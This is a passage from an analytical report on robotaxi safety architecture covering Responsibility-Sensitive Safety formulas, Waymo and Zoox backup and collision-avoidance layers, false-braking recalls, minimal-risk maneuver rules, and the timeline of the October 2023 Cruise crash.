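In its 2020 paper on safety methods, Waymo raised two objections to approaches that define a safe distance mathematically. One was that developers would find it hard to agree on the values to put into the formulas, especially as vehicles entered more complex conditions. The other was that some of these approaches concentrate on keeping the vehicle from being at fault and don't fully address how it should respond when someone else behaves unreasonably.

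The safe gap depends heavily on the values chosen. In the example with both cars at 15 meters per second, raising the robotaxi's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 meters per second squared cuts the gap from 25.7 to 15.0 meters. Shortening the response time instead, from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds, a value that Hasuo quotes from another study, cuts it to 20.9 meters. If there is no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the gap rises to 39.8 meters because the formula treats that car as stationary. The proof is valid for all of these values, so it can't show which are right.

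Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very hard braking by others covers more real situations but leads to extremely defensive driving. They argue that regulators should choose reasonable values for such assumptions. Mobileye compares this choice to setting a speed limit, which balances risk against convenience.

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024), by two of the original RSS authors, calls for each developer to be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. It also requires a system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. This second requirement brings back some of the statistical evidence that RSS was meant to make less important.

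Cautious rules also have practical drawbacks. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested an RSS-based check alongside other safety designs. When the RSS check intervened, the vehicle had to make an emergency stop at 8 meters per second squared and could not continue while an object remained in front of it. With a design that used three separate driving channels, the vehicle kept going more often and seldom needed to brake so hard.

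Proponents of RSS and the Safety Force Field can partly answer the objection about other people's behavior. The fifth rule of RSS requires a vehicle to avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another, whoever is to blame. Nistér and colleagues say that the Safety Force Field always requires braking for a pedestrian who steps into the road, even against a red signal. Both groups also point out that no method can protect a car that others have boxed in.

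The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these duties. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) states it for the case where all road users comply with RSS. When somebody doesn't, the vehicle may have to swerve, but the basic following rule covers only braking. Hasuo describes an extension that adds swerves, but Nistér and colleagues warn that improvised evasive maneuvers can endanger other road users. Waymo's objection therefore still applies. A vehicle could follow the rules perfectly and still have crashes that a skilled driver would have avoided.

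### Waymo's validation layer

In December 2025, Waymo wrote that a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the trajectories its generative model produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an independent, "AI-based" layer that checks every proposed trajectory against traffic laws and hard limits based on physics. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer non-negotiable for operating safely at scale.

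It is unclear how a check can be both AI-based and hard. A computer can use simple arithmetic to test a physical limit, such as whether the tires have enough grip for a planned turn. But traffic law sometimes needs interpretation, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light, and a learned model may be better at that. Waymo may use learned software to interpret the scene and fixed rules to accept or reject the path, but it says only that the checks incorporate "techniques like Reinforcement Learning" (learning by trial and error from rewards) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a learned model makes the final decision, the classic argument for Simplex doesn't fully apply, because it depends on a monitor simple enough to verify.

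Waymo has not published which limits and laws the layer enforces, what values it uses, or which parts are learned. It also does not say whether a rejected path leads to another proposal, to braking or to a minimal-risk maneuver. Outsiders cannot tell how much the layer adds to the vehicle's safety without figures for how often it intervenes, how often it does so unnecessarily and how many dangerous paths it misses.

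The source of the layer's inputs is also unclear. According to the December post, the network that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and the system's readable list of objects supports safety checks while the vehicle is driving. This suggests the layer shares at least some information with the software it checks. If it relies on the same object list, the check will also miss any cyclist the list omits.

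## Separate collision-avoidance systems running beneath the main planner

A collision-avoidance system with its own perception can detect a cyclist that the main software has missed. It works much like automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car, which stays inactive until a crash is close and then brakes. In a robotaxi, the main software takes the driver's place, and the collision-avoidance system can also receive the main software's planned path.

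Zoox has disclosed more about such a system than Waymo has. Its safety case framework, which CleanTechnica reprints, describes an extra collision-checking layer that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to determine whether a planned trajectory is safe or requires intervention. The Next Web calls this layer one of the framework's "genuinely unusual" parts. The layer appears to be the Collision Avoidance System (CAS) mentioned in Zoox's job notices.

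The framework includes little detail about how the layer works. Patent documents, a Zoox manager's remarks and the job notices provide more. Patents describe designs that engineers have considered, and the vehicles on the road may differ from them.

### From sensor data to an obstacle

According to Zoox's *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* job notice, its collision-avoidance system (CAS) processes raw sensor data with "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning" to detect near-collisions along the intended path. Zoox's *Software Engineer* notice (September 2026) contains the same description. Because the CAS starts from raw data, omissions from the main object list do not carry over to it.

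An outside compilation, kvynlim (2026), in *Zoox Perception Stack*, quotes RJ He, Zoox's director of perception, on a backup called the Safety Net. He describes it as a "machine-learned algorithm" that detects objects on all sides of the vehicle and predicts their movement over a short time. A second backup uses geometry to find objects in the intended path. kvynlim (2026), in *Zoox Non-ML and Hybrid-ML Perception Techniques*, summarizes a Zoox patent for this kind of method, which has five steps:

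1. Mark out a corridor along the planned path, a little wider than the vehicle and long enough for it to stop in.
2. Discard the sensor measurements that fall outside the corridor.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining points to represent the road surface, giving more weight to low points because they are more likely to be road.
4. Treat points well above the curve as an object.
5. Intervene if the nearest object is closer than the vehicle's stopping distance.

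The method also intervenes if the road surface itself ends within the stopping distance, as it would at a collapsed bridge.

This geometric test does not need to classify objects. A network trained to recognize pedestrians might miss someone carrying a large sheet of cardboard, but the person and the cardboard would both produce points above the road. However, a thin object lying flat may be so close to the curve that the test treats it as road, and spray from a truck can produce points that resemble an object.

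The corridor test alone is also too late for a cyclist who is still beside the path, so the system has to estimate where the cyclist is going. *Perception Collision Avoidance*, a Zoox patent application (King, Kling and colleagues, 2020), suggests tracking objects with a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position from its last position and speed, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The second system projects each object forward and tests whether the robotaxi's planned path will meet it. In this design the second system has its own processors and may use only lidar and radar. It also has fewer processing steps than the main system, so there are fewer steps where an error can occur.

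### From a predicted collision to the brakes

The simplest measure of urgency is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. When the cyclist swings out around the parked van, the gap is 8 meters and the closing speed is 8 meters per second, so the time to collision is one second.

The collision-avoidance system has only half of that second to detect the movement, update its prediction and build up brake pressure. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 meters per second squared, it needs one second to slow to the cyclist's speed, and the gap shrinks by 4 meters in that time. The brakes must therefore take effect while the gap is still at least 4 meters, which is within half a second of the swerve.

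A fixed time threshold does not suit every speed. Suppose the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and the obstacle is stationary. At 13 meters per second, the robotaxi needs about 13 meters to stop, so it must brake one second before the collision would occur. At 29 meters per second, it needs about 58 meters, so it must brake two seconds before. If it waited until one second before, it would hit the obstacle at about 22 meters per second. Comparing the gap with the stopping distance, as the corridor method does, avoids this problem.

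For crossing traffic, the system must check timing as well as position. *Collision Prediction and Avoidance for Vehicles*, another patent application, describes software that represents the vehicle's path as a polygon and finds the zone where another road user's trajectory crosses it. The software estimates the collision risk from the predicted speeds and likely accelerations of both. If the robotaxi will leave the zone in one second and a pedestrian won't arrive for three, the robotaxi doesn't need to brake.

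In the design King and colleagues describe, the second system brakes as hard as possible along the planned path when the probability of a collision reaches a threshold. It makes a gentler stop when the main system has a fault, such as a loss of power or a missing signal. It also treats some planned paths as signs of a fault, such as one that changes suddenly from the previous path or crosses ground the vehicle can't drive on. During a gentle stop, it keeps checking for obstacles and can switch to hard braking.

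Later Zoox applications offer alternatives to an immediate emergency stop. In *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), the main system sends a backup trajectory along with its preferred one. According to the abstract, the second system selects the backup, which might slow the vehicle down, if the preferred trajectory is invalid. Laurense, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe a vehicle that begins to slow or stop after a trigger, but returns to a normal trajectory if the trigger disappears. Braking at 8 meters per second squared for 0.3 seconds before returning would slow the vehicle by only about 2.4 meters per second, or 5 miles per hour.

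### What makes a backup independent

Waymo says its vehicles have multiple backup systems, "including independent collision avoidance systems", that constantly scan the road just ahead of and behind the vehicle for pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. According to Waymo, these backups brake when the main software misses an obstacle ahead or fails to react to it, which the company expects to happen rarely. Waymo does not explain what it means by "independent".

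Two systems can be separate in some respects and share a weakness in others. The companies have disclosed the following:

| What could be separate | Zoox | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Raw data from the vehicle's sensor suite, possibly shared with the main system | Not disclosed |
| Algorithms | Own perception, partly geometric and partly learned | "Independent", with no methods given |
| Training data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
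| Computer | Separate processors in a patent application, production design not disclosed | Not disclosed for collision avoidance |
| Team | Own perception, planning and verification groups | Not disclosed |

Zoox's *Director Collision Avoidance System* job notice describes the CAS as processing raw data from the vehicle's sensors, so the two systems may share some of them. If both read the same lidar, mud on its window affects both. Separate sensors of the same type can still degrade together, since smoke can weaken every camera on the vehicle. A lidar-and-radar design like the one in the 2020 application would avoid dependence on cameras, but it would lose the cameras' ability to distinguish a plastic bag from a rock.

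Using different algorithms helps when one of them has a blind spot. A geometric method can detect a fallen tree without labeled examples of one, but the learned parts of Zoox's system depend on their training data. If the people who labeled the images rarely marked pedestrians lying in the road, two differently designed networks trained on those images could both miss such a pedestrian.

A separate computer mainly protects against faults, such as a crashed process. Separate teams make it less likely that one programmer's mistake ends up in both systems, although the teams may still work from the same list of hazards. According to Zoox's notice for the software engineer, CAS staff collaborate with the main software teams. They need this contact because the two systems exchange data, but it can also lead them to share assumptions.

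A separate collision-avoidance system cannot be fully independent of the main planner. If it checks the planned path, it has to receive that path from the planner. Both systems also act through the same wheels and tires, so a second detector cannot shorten the stopping distance on ice.

### How often both systems fail

Suppose the main system misses one hazard in a million and the backup misses one in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both fail once in 100 million hazards:

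1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000

Suppose that a tenth of the main system's misses have a cause that also defeats the backup, such as thick smoke. The backup fails in all of those cases and in 1 percent of the rest, so it fails in 10.9 percent of the main system's misses (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109). Both systems now fail together about once in 9.2 million hazards, nearly 11 times as often as before.

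More generally, if p is the main system's miss rate, q is the backup's miss rate when there is no shared cause, and c is the share of the main system's misses that also defeat the backup, then:

joint failure rate = p × [c + (1 − c) × q]

With the same p and q, the result depends heavily on c:

| Share of main-system misses that also defeat the backup | Joint failures per 100 million hazards |
|---|---|
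| 0 | 1 |
| 1 percent | 2 |
| 10 percent | 11 |
| 50 percent | 51 |

When the share is 10 percent, making the backup ten times better at the other hazards reduces joint failures only from 10.9 to 10.1 per 100 million. Cutting the share to 1 percent instead reduces them to 2. A developer in this position would gain far more from a different type of sensor or method than from a more accurate version of the same one.

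The share of the main system's misses that the backup catches is hard to measure. If the main system missed one hazard in a million, engineers would have to collect 100 million hazards to find 100 misses. They could instead delete objects from the main system's output and test whether the backup brakes, but most of those objects would be ones the main system had detected easily, and the backup would probably detect them easily too. The hazards that the main system actually misses may have poor lighting, unusual shapes or weak sensor returns.

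According to the framework, Zoox keeps a separate set of simulated collision-avoidance scenarios that seldom appear in its driving logs and are too rare to have much effect on its overall risk estimate. The robotaxi must perform at least as well as nominal human drivers in this set. These tests evaluate the whole vehicle in scenarios Zoox chose, and Zoox has not published how often the collision-avoidance system catches a hazard after the main system misses it.

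### False alarms and the hard-braking recalls

A backup can also brake when it should not. Suppose a motorcycle is following a robotaxi, both traveling at 13 meters per second, and the robotaxi brakes at 8 meters per second squared for an obstacle that does not exist. The robotaxi stops in about 10.6 meters. If the motorcyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared, the motorcycle needs 27.1 meters to stop. It will hit the robotaxi unless it was at least 16.5 meters behind when the robotaxi began braking.

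Cruise and Zoox both recalled their software over the risk of rear-end collisions after hard braking. NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise in December 2022, after three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. A safety driver was on board each time. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles and identifies eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may be related.

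Cruise gives three possible reasons for the braking. Its software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, its sensors could become less precise at such short range, or the vehicle could respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead unrelated to the follower. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and had presented data showing that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. That comparison is relevant to how common the problem was, but it does not show whether the braking in these crashes was necessary.

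Zoox's recall followed two crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and moved across its lane. Zoox says the software incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked. Braking for someone approaching from behind can cause a rear-end collision.

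Claims Journal (2025) adds that the first problem could occur when the vehicle's traffic light had just turned green and a bicyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was low in severity. Zoox reported no further occurrences after April 28, 2024, and none at any time on its driverless test robotaxis.

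None of these filings identifies the layer that braked. Cruise attributes the braking to "the Cruise ADS" and Zoox to "the Zoox ADS software", and either term could cover both the main software and any backup. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) describes updates to "perception, prediction, and planning", which suggests the main software but doesn't rule out a separate braking system. Zoox's phrase about anticipating a collision could describe the CAS, but an ordinary planner also anticipates collisions. The recalls therefore show the effects false braking can have, but outsiders can't use them to calculate a backup's false-alarm rate.

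Hard braking can also hurt people inside the vehicle. Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that hard braking injured test drivers at both companies. A robotaxi passenger may be less prepared for a sudden stop than a test driver whose job is to watch the road.

### Why backups act late and rarely

King and colleagues propose that the second system take over only when a collision is imminent, when the system is highly confident that one will happen, or both.

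A simple prediction gets worse quickly as it extends into the future. Suppose a pedestrian is walking toward the curb at 1.5 meters per second and is 3 meters from the robotaxi's path. A tracker that projects the current speed forward will predict that the pedestrian enters the path in two seconds. Most pedestrians stop at the curb, so a backup collision-avoidance system that acted on this prediction would brake for many people who were never going to step out. If the backup waits another second, it will have a better measurement of whether the pedestrian is slowing down. In the meantime, the main planner can respond more gently, such as by easing off the throttle.

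The second reason is that the main system misses hazards so rarely that false alarms can easily outnumber the misses. Suppose a robotaxi meets 100 hazards an hour and its main system misses one in a million, which is one miss every 10,000 hours. If the backup checks the road ten times a second and one check in a million causes false braking, it will brake falsely about once every 28 hours, or about 360 times for each hazard the main system misses.

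Checking again before braking can reduce false alarms. Zoox's *Collision Avoidance Planning System* patent describes a system that calculates the probability of a collision, updates the positions of the vehicle and the object, and calculates it again. This can filter out a momentary sensor error, such as one caused by a burst of spray. At ten checks a second, waiting for one more check takes 0.1 seconds, a fifth of the half-second available after the cyclist swings out.

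Developers can also raise the confidence required before the backup brakes, but it will then miss more real hazards. The effect on safety again depends on how many misses the two systems share. If a stricter threshold raises the backup's miss rate from 1 to 5 percent, joint failures become five times as frequent when the systems fail independently. If a tenth of the main system's misses are hazards the backup would miss at either threshold, joint failures rise only from 10.9 to 14.5 per 100 million hazards. A stricter threshold removes less protection when the systems share many weaknesses, because the backup was providing less to begin with.

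## How a vehicle chooses and carries out a minimal-risk maneuver

A minimal-risk maneuver can take from a few seconds to several minutes, whereas a collision-avoidance system deals with one obstacle over a second or two. The maneuver usually leaves the vehicle stopped until a person or the vehicle itself resolves the problem, so the developer has to consider both the drive to the stopping place and the wait there.

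### Five options

Uber (2025), which offers other companies' robotaxis through its app, publishes safety guidelines for those companies. The guidelines give three examples of responses to a fault: stopping in the lane, stopping outside it, and returning to a location in a degraded mode. A finer division gives five options, listed here from the least abrupt to the most:

| Maneuver | What must still work | Main danger |
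|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip with reduced ability | All driving functions, at a lower standard, and a reliable measure of what the vehicle has lost | Another fault, or a situation beyond the weakened system |
| Drive to a parking place | The same functions for a shorter time | More time in traffic than an immediate stop |
| Pull onto the shoulder | Perception ahead, beside and behind, plus planning, steering and brakes | Hitting someone while changing lanes or on the shoulder |
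| Stop in the lane | Steering, brakes and enough perception to follow the lane | A collision from behind |
| Brake at once | Brakes and a computer to command them | A collision from behind, or leaving the lane on a bend |

A vehicle that continues with reduced ability has to drive within its new limits. Suppose damage to a lidar cuts the distance at which a robotaxi can reliably detect obstacles to 50 meters. If the robotaxi reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 meters per second squared, it can stop within 50 meters at speeds up to about 18 meters per second (40 miles per hour). It could finish a trip on city streets but should stay off the freeway.

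The gentler maneuvers depend most on the learned software, while emergency braking needs hardly any of it. For example, a vehicle that pulls over because its perception has become unreliable must use that same perception to judge whether the shoulder is empty.

### How the vehicle might choose

In its 2020 paper, Waymo says its response to a fault considers the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. The right choice depends on the type and extent of the failure and on the traffic immediately around the vehicle. Waymo doesn't publish the procedure itself, but one that fits this description would have four steps:

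1. Determine which functions still work, and rule out any maneuver that needs a missing one.
2. List the stopping places the vehicle can reach with those functions, such as a side street, the shoulder or its current lane.
3. For each place, add the risk of getting there to the risk of standing there until someone clears the vehicle.
4. Begin the maneuver with the lowest total, and repeat the procedure as the traffic or the vehicle's condition changes.

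The vehicle may need to change from one type of maneuver to another if, for example, a parked truck turns out to occupy the shoulder. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the maneuver standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has a section on these changes.

The third step can be written as a formula:

total risk = m + rT

Here m is the risk of the maneuver, r is the risk per minute of standing in the chosen place, and T is the number of minutes the vehicle stays there. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, pulling onto the shoulder has a maneuver risk of 4 and a standing risk of 0.1 per minute, while stopping in the lane has a maneuver risk of 1 and a standing risk of 1 per minute. If the vehicle waits 20 minutes, the total risk is 6 on the shoulder and 21 in the lane. Stopping in the lane is less risky only if the vehicle can leave within about 3.3 minutes.

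The vehicle can't determine T from its sensors alone, because T may depend on how soon a person answers a request for help or a tow truck arrives. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites earlier research that also considers how often minimal-risk maneuvers occur. A fleet that stops often in fairly safe places could create more risk than one that rarely stops but chooses worse places.

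### Two stops

A robotaxi traveling on a city street at 11 meters per second (about 25 miles per hour) and braking at 3 meters per second squared stops in about 4 seconds and covers about 20 meters. Its sensors had probably covered that stretch of road before the fault, so it could follow a stored path for most of the way, although it would not see a pedestrian who stepped out after its sensors failed.

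On a freeway, the same vehicle is traveling at 29 meters per second and brakes more gently, at 2 meters per second squared, so it needs about 15 seconds and 210 meters to stop. If the road bends with a radius of 500 meters, the road curves about 44 meters away from a straight line over that distance. Traffic also changes during such a long stop. A car 210 meters behind when braking begins, holding a steady 29 meters per second, would reach the stopping point just as the robotaxi came to rest.

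The robotaxi must therefore see and steer for almost 15 seconds after the fault. Harder braking shortens that time, but it also gives the driver behind less time to react. Suppose a car is following 29 meters behind at the same speed, and its driver can brake at 6 meters per second squared:

| Robotaxi's braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Time the driver behind has to react |
|---|---|---|---|
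| 2 m/s² | 14.5 s | 210 m | 4.4 s |
| 4 m/s² | 7.3 s | 105 m | 2.2 s |
| 8 m/s² | 3.6 s | 53 m | 0.4 s |

The middle rate, 4 meters per second squared, appears in draft international rules. A May 2026 amendment sets it for the fallback in one of their tables, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). At 8 meters per second squared, even an attentive following driver would probably hit the robotaxi. A vehicle that can still detect its surroundings and steer therefore has good reason to brake gently. One that can do neither has to brake harder and accept a higher risk of being hit from behind, because this shortens the distance it travels without sensing the road.

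### What the rules require

ISO 23793-1, the ISO standard on minimal-risk maneuvers published in July 2024, distinguishes a straight stop, an in-lane stop and a road-shoulder stop (ISO, 2024). It provides control strategies and test procedures for the first two. The standard applies to light-duty vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, not heavy trucks, and does not cover how the system detects that it needs a maneuver.

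ISO registered a second part, on road-shoulder stops, as a new project in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still describe it as a draft. A robotaxi developer can therefore test an in-lane stop against a published ISO procedure, but not a shoulder stop, which is often safer.

The United Nations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, 2026). One is a UN Regulation, under which authorities approve types of vehicle. The other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement, to which the United States belongs. As of early December 2026, the UN Regulation was not in force because its treaty procedure was not complete. The United Nations notified member countries of the text, provisionally numbered 185, on July 30 (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months, the regulation will take effect at the end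 of January 2027 at the earliest.

The UN text uses the term "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the performance requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how it should get there or where it should stop. Under proposed guidance, the vehicle should be stationary with its parking brake on. Examples of final positions in the guidance include the current lane, the shoulder, a place beyond the next highway exit and the nearest parking spot.

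This leaves a gap in the reporting rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal submitted in April, points out that a manufacturer must report a failure to reach a minimal-risk condition when one is necessary, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe place. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that a vehicle must aim, after leaving the ODD, to stop in a safe location where traffic rules allow stopping.

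GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the UN rules rely more on a safety case, monitoring after launch and audits of the manufacturer's safety management than on pass-fail tests. The manufacturer will therefore have to provide much of the argument that its vehicle stops in suitable places.

German law already requires a minimal-risk maneuver. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) translates the relevant part of the Road Traffic Act, under which a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must put itself into a state that minimizes risk when it reaches a system limit, suffers a malfunction that impairs the function, or reaches the edge of its defined operating range. According to the paper, a separate ordinance requires a remote operator to assess the situation afterwards.

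On July 30, 2026, China published a mandatory standard that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 4 vehicle to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

Kröger and Brettin describe the US system as one of voluntary self-assessment, in which manufacturers publish safety reports and refer to federal guidance. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked for views on the draft global technical regulation, including possible conflicts with existing US standards. Under the agreement, each member country is expected to begin incorporating some or all of an established regulation into its own rules, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. UN adoption alone therefore does not bind US robotaxi companies.

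Uber notes that state and local rules vary widely, including on how to evaluate whether a vehicle operates safely. Uber asks its partners for a safety plan and suggests that the plan cover how they detect faults and which maneuvers they might use. It does not prescribe a maneuver or verify the evidence behind a partner's plan.

### Stopping without reading the surroundings

Brettin and colleagues argue that a vehicle is not performing a minimal-risk maneuver if it stops without analyzing its environment. Such a stop may reach a minimal risk condition by chance, but so may any other maneuver. To minimize risk, the vehicle must detect what is around it and choose a path accordingly. Failing to do so can cause harm, as when a Cruise vehicle pulled over in October 2023 and dragged a pedestrian who was under it.

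The paper by Brettin and colleagues is mainly conceptual. They compare the definitions in different standards, describe the modes of a vehicle that a remote operator can advise or drive, and apply their proposal to a construction zone. For evidence on braking, they cite an earlier simulation study by several members of the group, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line while another vehicle follows. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the vehicle behind reacted. Under their assumptions, braking in a straight line was unsafe, and a rear-end collision was highly probable even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. Brettin and colleagues also cite British guidance on remote operation, which warns that a straight-line stop probably carries more than a low risk in many situations.

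The simulation result is more relevant to a robotaxi that has lost its main driving software and can only brake than to one that has lost its connection. A robotaxi without a connection can normally still detect its surroundings and steer, so it has options that the simulated car lacked.

Brettin and colleagues describe a harder problem, which arises when a vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD). For example, a remote operator might guide a robotaxi through a construction zone outside its ODD. If the robotaxi then needs a minimal-risk maneuver, its automated driving system (ADS) has to perform the maneuver in conditions it was not designed for. They propose a dedicated system whose only function is to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Remote operation would be allowed only where this system works.

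The separate system that Brettin and colleagues propose conflicts with ISO 23793-1, which treats the maneuver as a function of the ADS and rules out a dedicated one. A system that only has to stop the vehicle could be simpler to develop than one that has to complete trips, but they acknowledge that it would have to handle the difficult scenes that led engineers to exclude some conditions from the ODD.

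### When a stopped vehicle is in the way

Tandon and colleagues list 11 public reports of stopped vehicles and other encounters between automated vehicles and people, drawn from news outlets, public agencies and a California legislative hearing. They classify the problem in each report as one of perception, planning or control.

Severe weather in Austin once led several robotaxis to pull over. The fallback did stop the vehicles, but some of them partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. San Francisco's transportation agency reported repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes that held up buses, light rail and streetcars. At a 2024 legislative hearing, lawmakers heard that an automated vehicle had blocked emergency vehicles and prevented police from responding to a mass shooting.

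All of these vehicles may have reached a minimal risk condition under J3016. The definition covers the risk of a crash, but not the harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

The list shows that these problems occur, but not how often. Five of the 11 entries come from the one hearing. Some entries do not concern a fallback stop, such as a vehicle that drove at night without headlights and one that drove away from police officers. One involves a delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues say their sample is small and blame inconsistent reporting for the lack of a complete record. Without the number of stops that caused no trouble, nobody can use the list to calculate the risk of stopping or compare it with the risk of driving on.

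Some researchers recommend that vehicles learn to follow instructions from people at the scene. In one study they cite, a neural network recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. The delay would matter little to a stationary vehicle, but a misread gesture could send it into an emergency scene. The study tested the network under controlled conditions, and it might do worse in smoke or when something blocks the view.

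Tandon and colleagues accept that stopping reduces the immediate risk of a collision, and they say a vehicle with a mechanical failure, or with sensors degraded by bad weather, should stop as soon as possible. Slowing down also makes any collision less severe, since halving the vehicle's speed removes three-quarters of its kinetic energy. Once the vehicle has stopped, a mistaken prediction can no longer cause it to drive into anyone.

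This is a good defense of stopping when the vehicle can't trust its perception, because it would need that perception to move out of an ambulance's way safely. The defense is weaker when every part works and the vehicle has stopped only because it doesn't understand the scene. That vehicle may be able to clear the road safely once a person explains what is happening.

### Leaving the stopped state

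Most research on minimal-risk maneuvers covers only the period until the vehicle stops, but Kröger and Brettin study what happens afterward. They compiled nearly 30 reasons for a maneuver and sorted them into three groups: failures and changes in conditions inside the ODD, reaching the limits of the ODD, and events that the designers had not considered. For five of these reasons, they held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants and drew "scenario trees". Each tree starts from one cause, such as a failure of the vehicle's internal power supply, and branches through yes-or-no questions to different outcomes.

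In most of the cases studied, the vehicle could begin the maneuver safely and reach a minimal risk condition, which supports stopping as a default. In some cases, it would have kept driving in a way that broke traffic rules or went beyond what it was designed to do. Many of the sequences ended with the vehicle returning temporarily to traffic to reduce its risk, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. The trees assign no probabilities, so they don't show how likely each outcome is.

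Deciding whether to move a stopped vehicle is hardest in a freeway lane. Fast-approaching traffic is a strong reason to move it, but if a remote operator tries to get it to the shoulder, the connection may drop partway, the faulty vehicle may swerve into another lane, or drivers who expect it to stay still may be surprised. On a city street, the speed difference is smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars, so the operator usually has more time. On either road, the operator sees the scene mainly through the vehicle's own sensors, which may be what has failed.

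The rules on when a vehicle may resume driving after a stop are brief. Kröger and Brettin report that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers type approval of fully automated vehicles, requires self-checks or a human operator to confirm that the cause of the stop is gone before the vehicle drives on. ISO 23793-1 always requires human involvement. In Germany and Switzerland, the operator checks maneuvers that the ADS proposes and may accept one. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for a vehicle whose fault persists or that has lost only part of its capability, for example because its backup power supply failed.

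The study covers privately owned cars. A robotaxi company may be able to clear a vehicle sooner because it has its own control center and field staff, but several of its vehicles might need the same stretch of shoulder at once.

Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the ODD to places where a minimal-risk maneuver would end at an acceptable level of risk. A robotaxi might be able to cross a long freeway bridge without difficulty, but if the bridge had no shoulder, a fault could leave the vehicle stopped in fast traffic. Under their proposal, the robotaxi might have to take another route.

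## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and the pull-over that followed it

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. It stopped with her underneath, then attempted a minimal-risk maneuver, pulling over and dragging her about 20 feet. The maneuver worked as designed except that the software had located her incorrectly.

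Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the two reports together, with parts of Exponent's redacted. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and staff and did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman (2024) of Carnegie Mellon University combines the timelines from both reports and advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

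The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian. Most of the figures come from Exponent, but Koopman took the first two speeds from Exponent's graphs.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 s | She pauses in the next lane | 15.0 mph |
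| −2.9 s | A Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 s | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It begins to pull over | Rising, to 7.7 mph at most |
| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed mismatch triggers a stop | 7.7 mph or less |
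| 8.8 s | It comes to rest | 0 mph |

### Before the first stop

The robotaxi and the Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her to the right. Its driver fled.

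The robotaxi tracked the pedestrian correctly for about 35 seconds, until the Nissan hit her. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan became consistent with a collision almost two seconds before impact. The planner did not respond because it checked only whether she or the Nissan would cross the robotaxi's own path.

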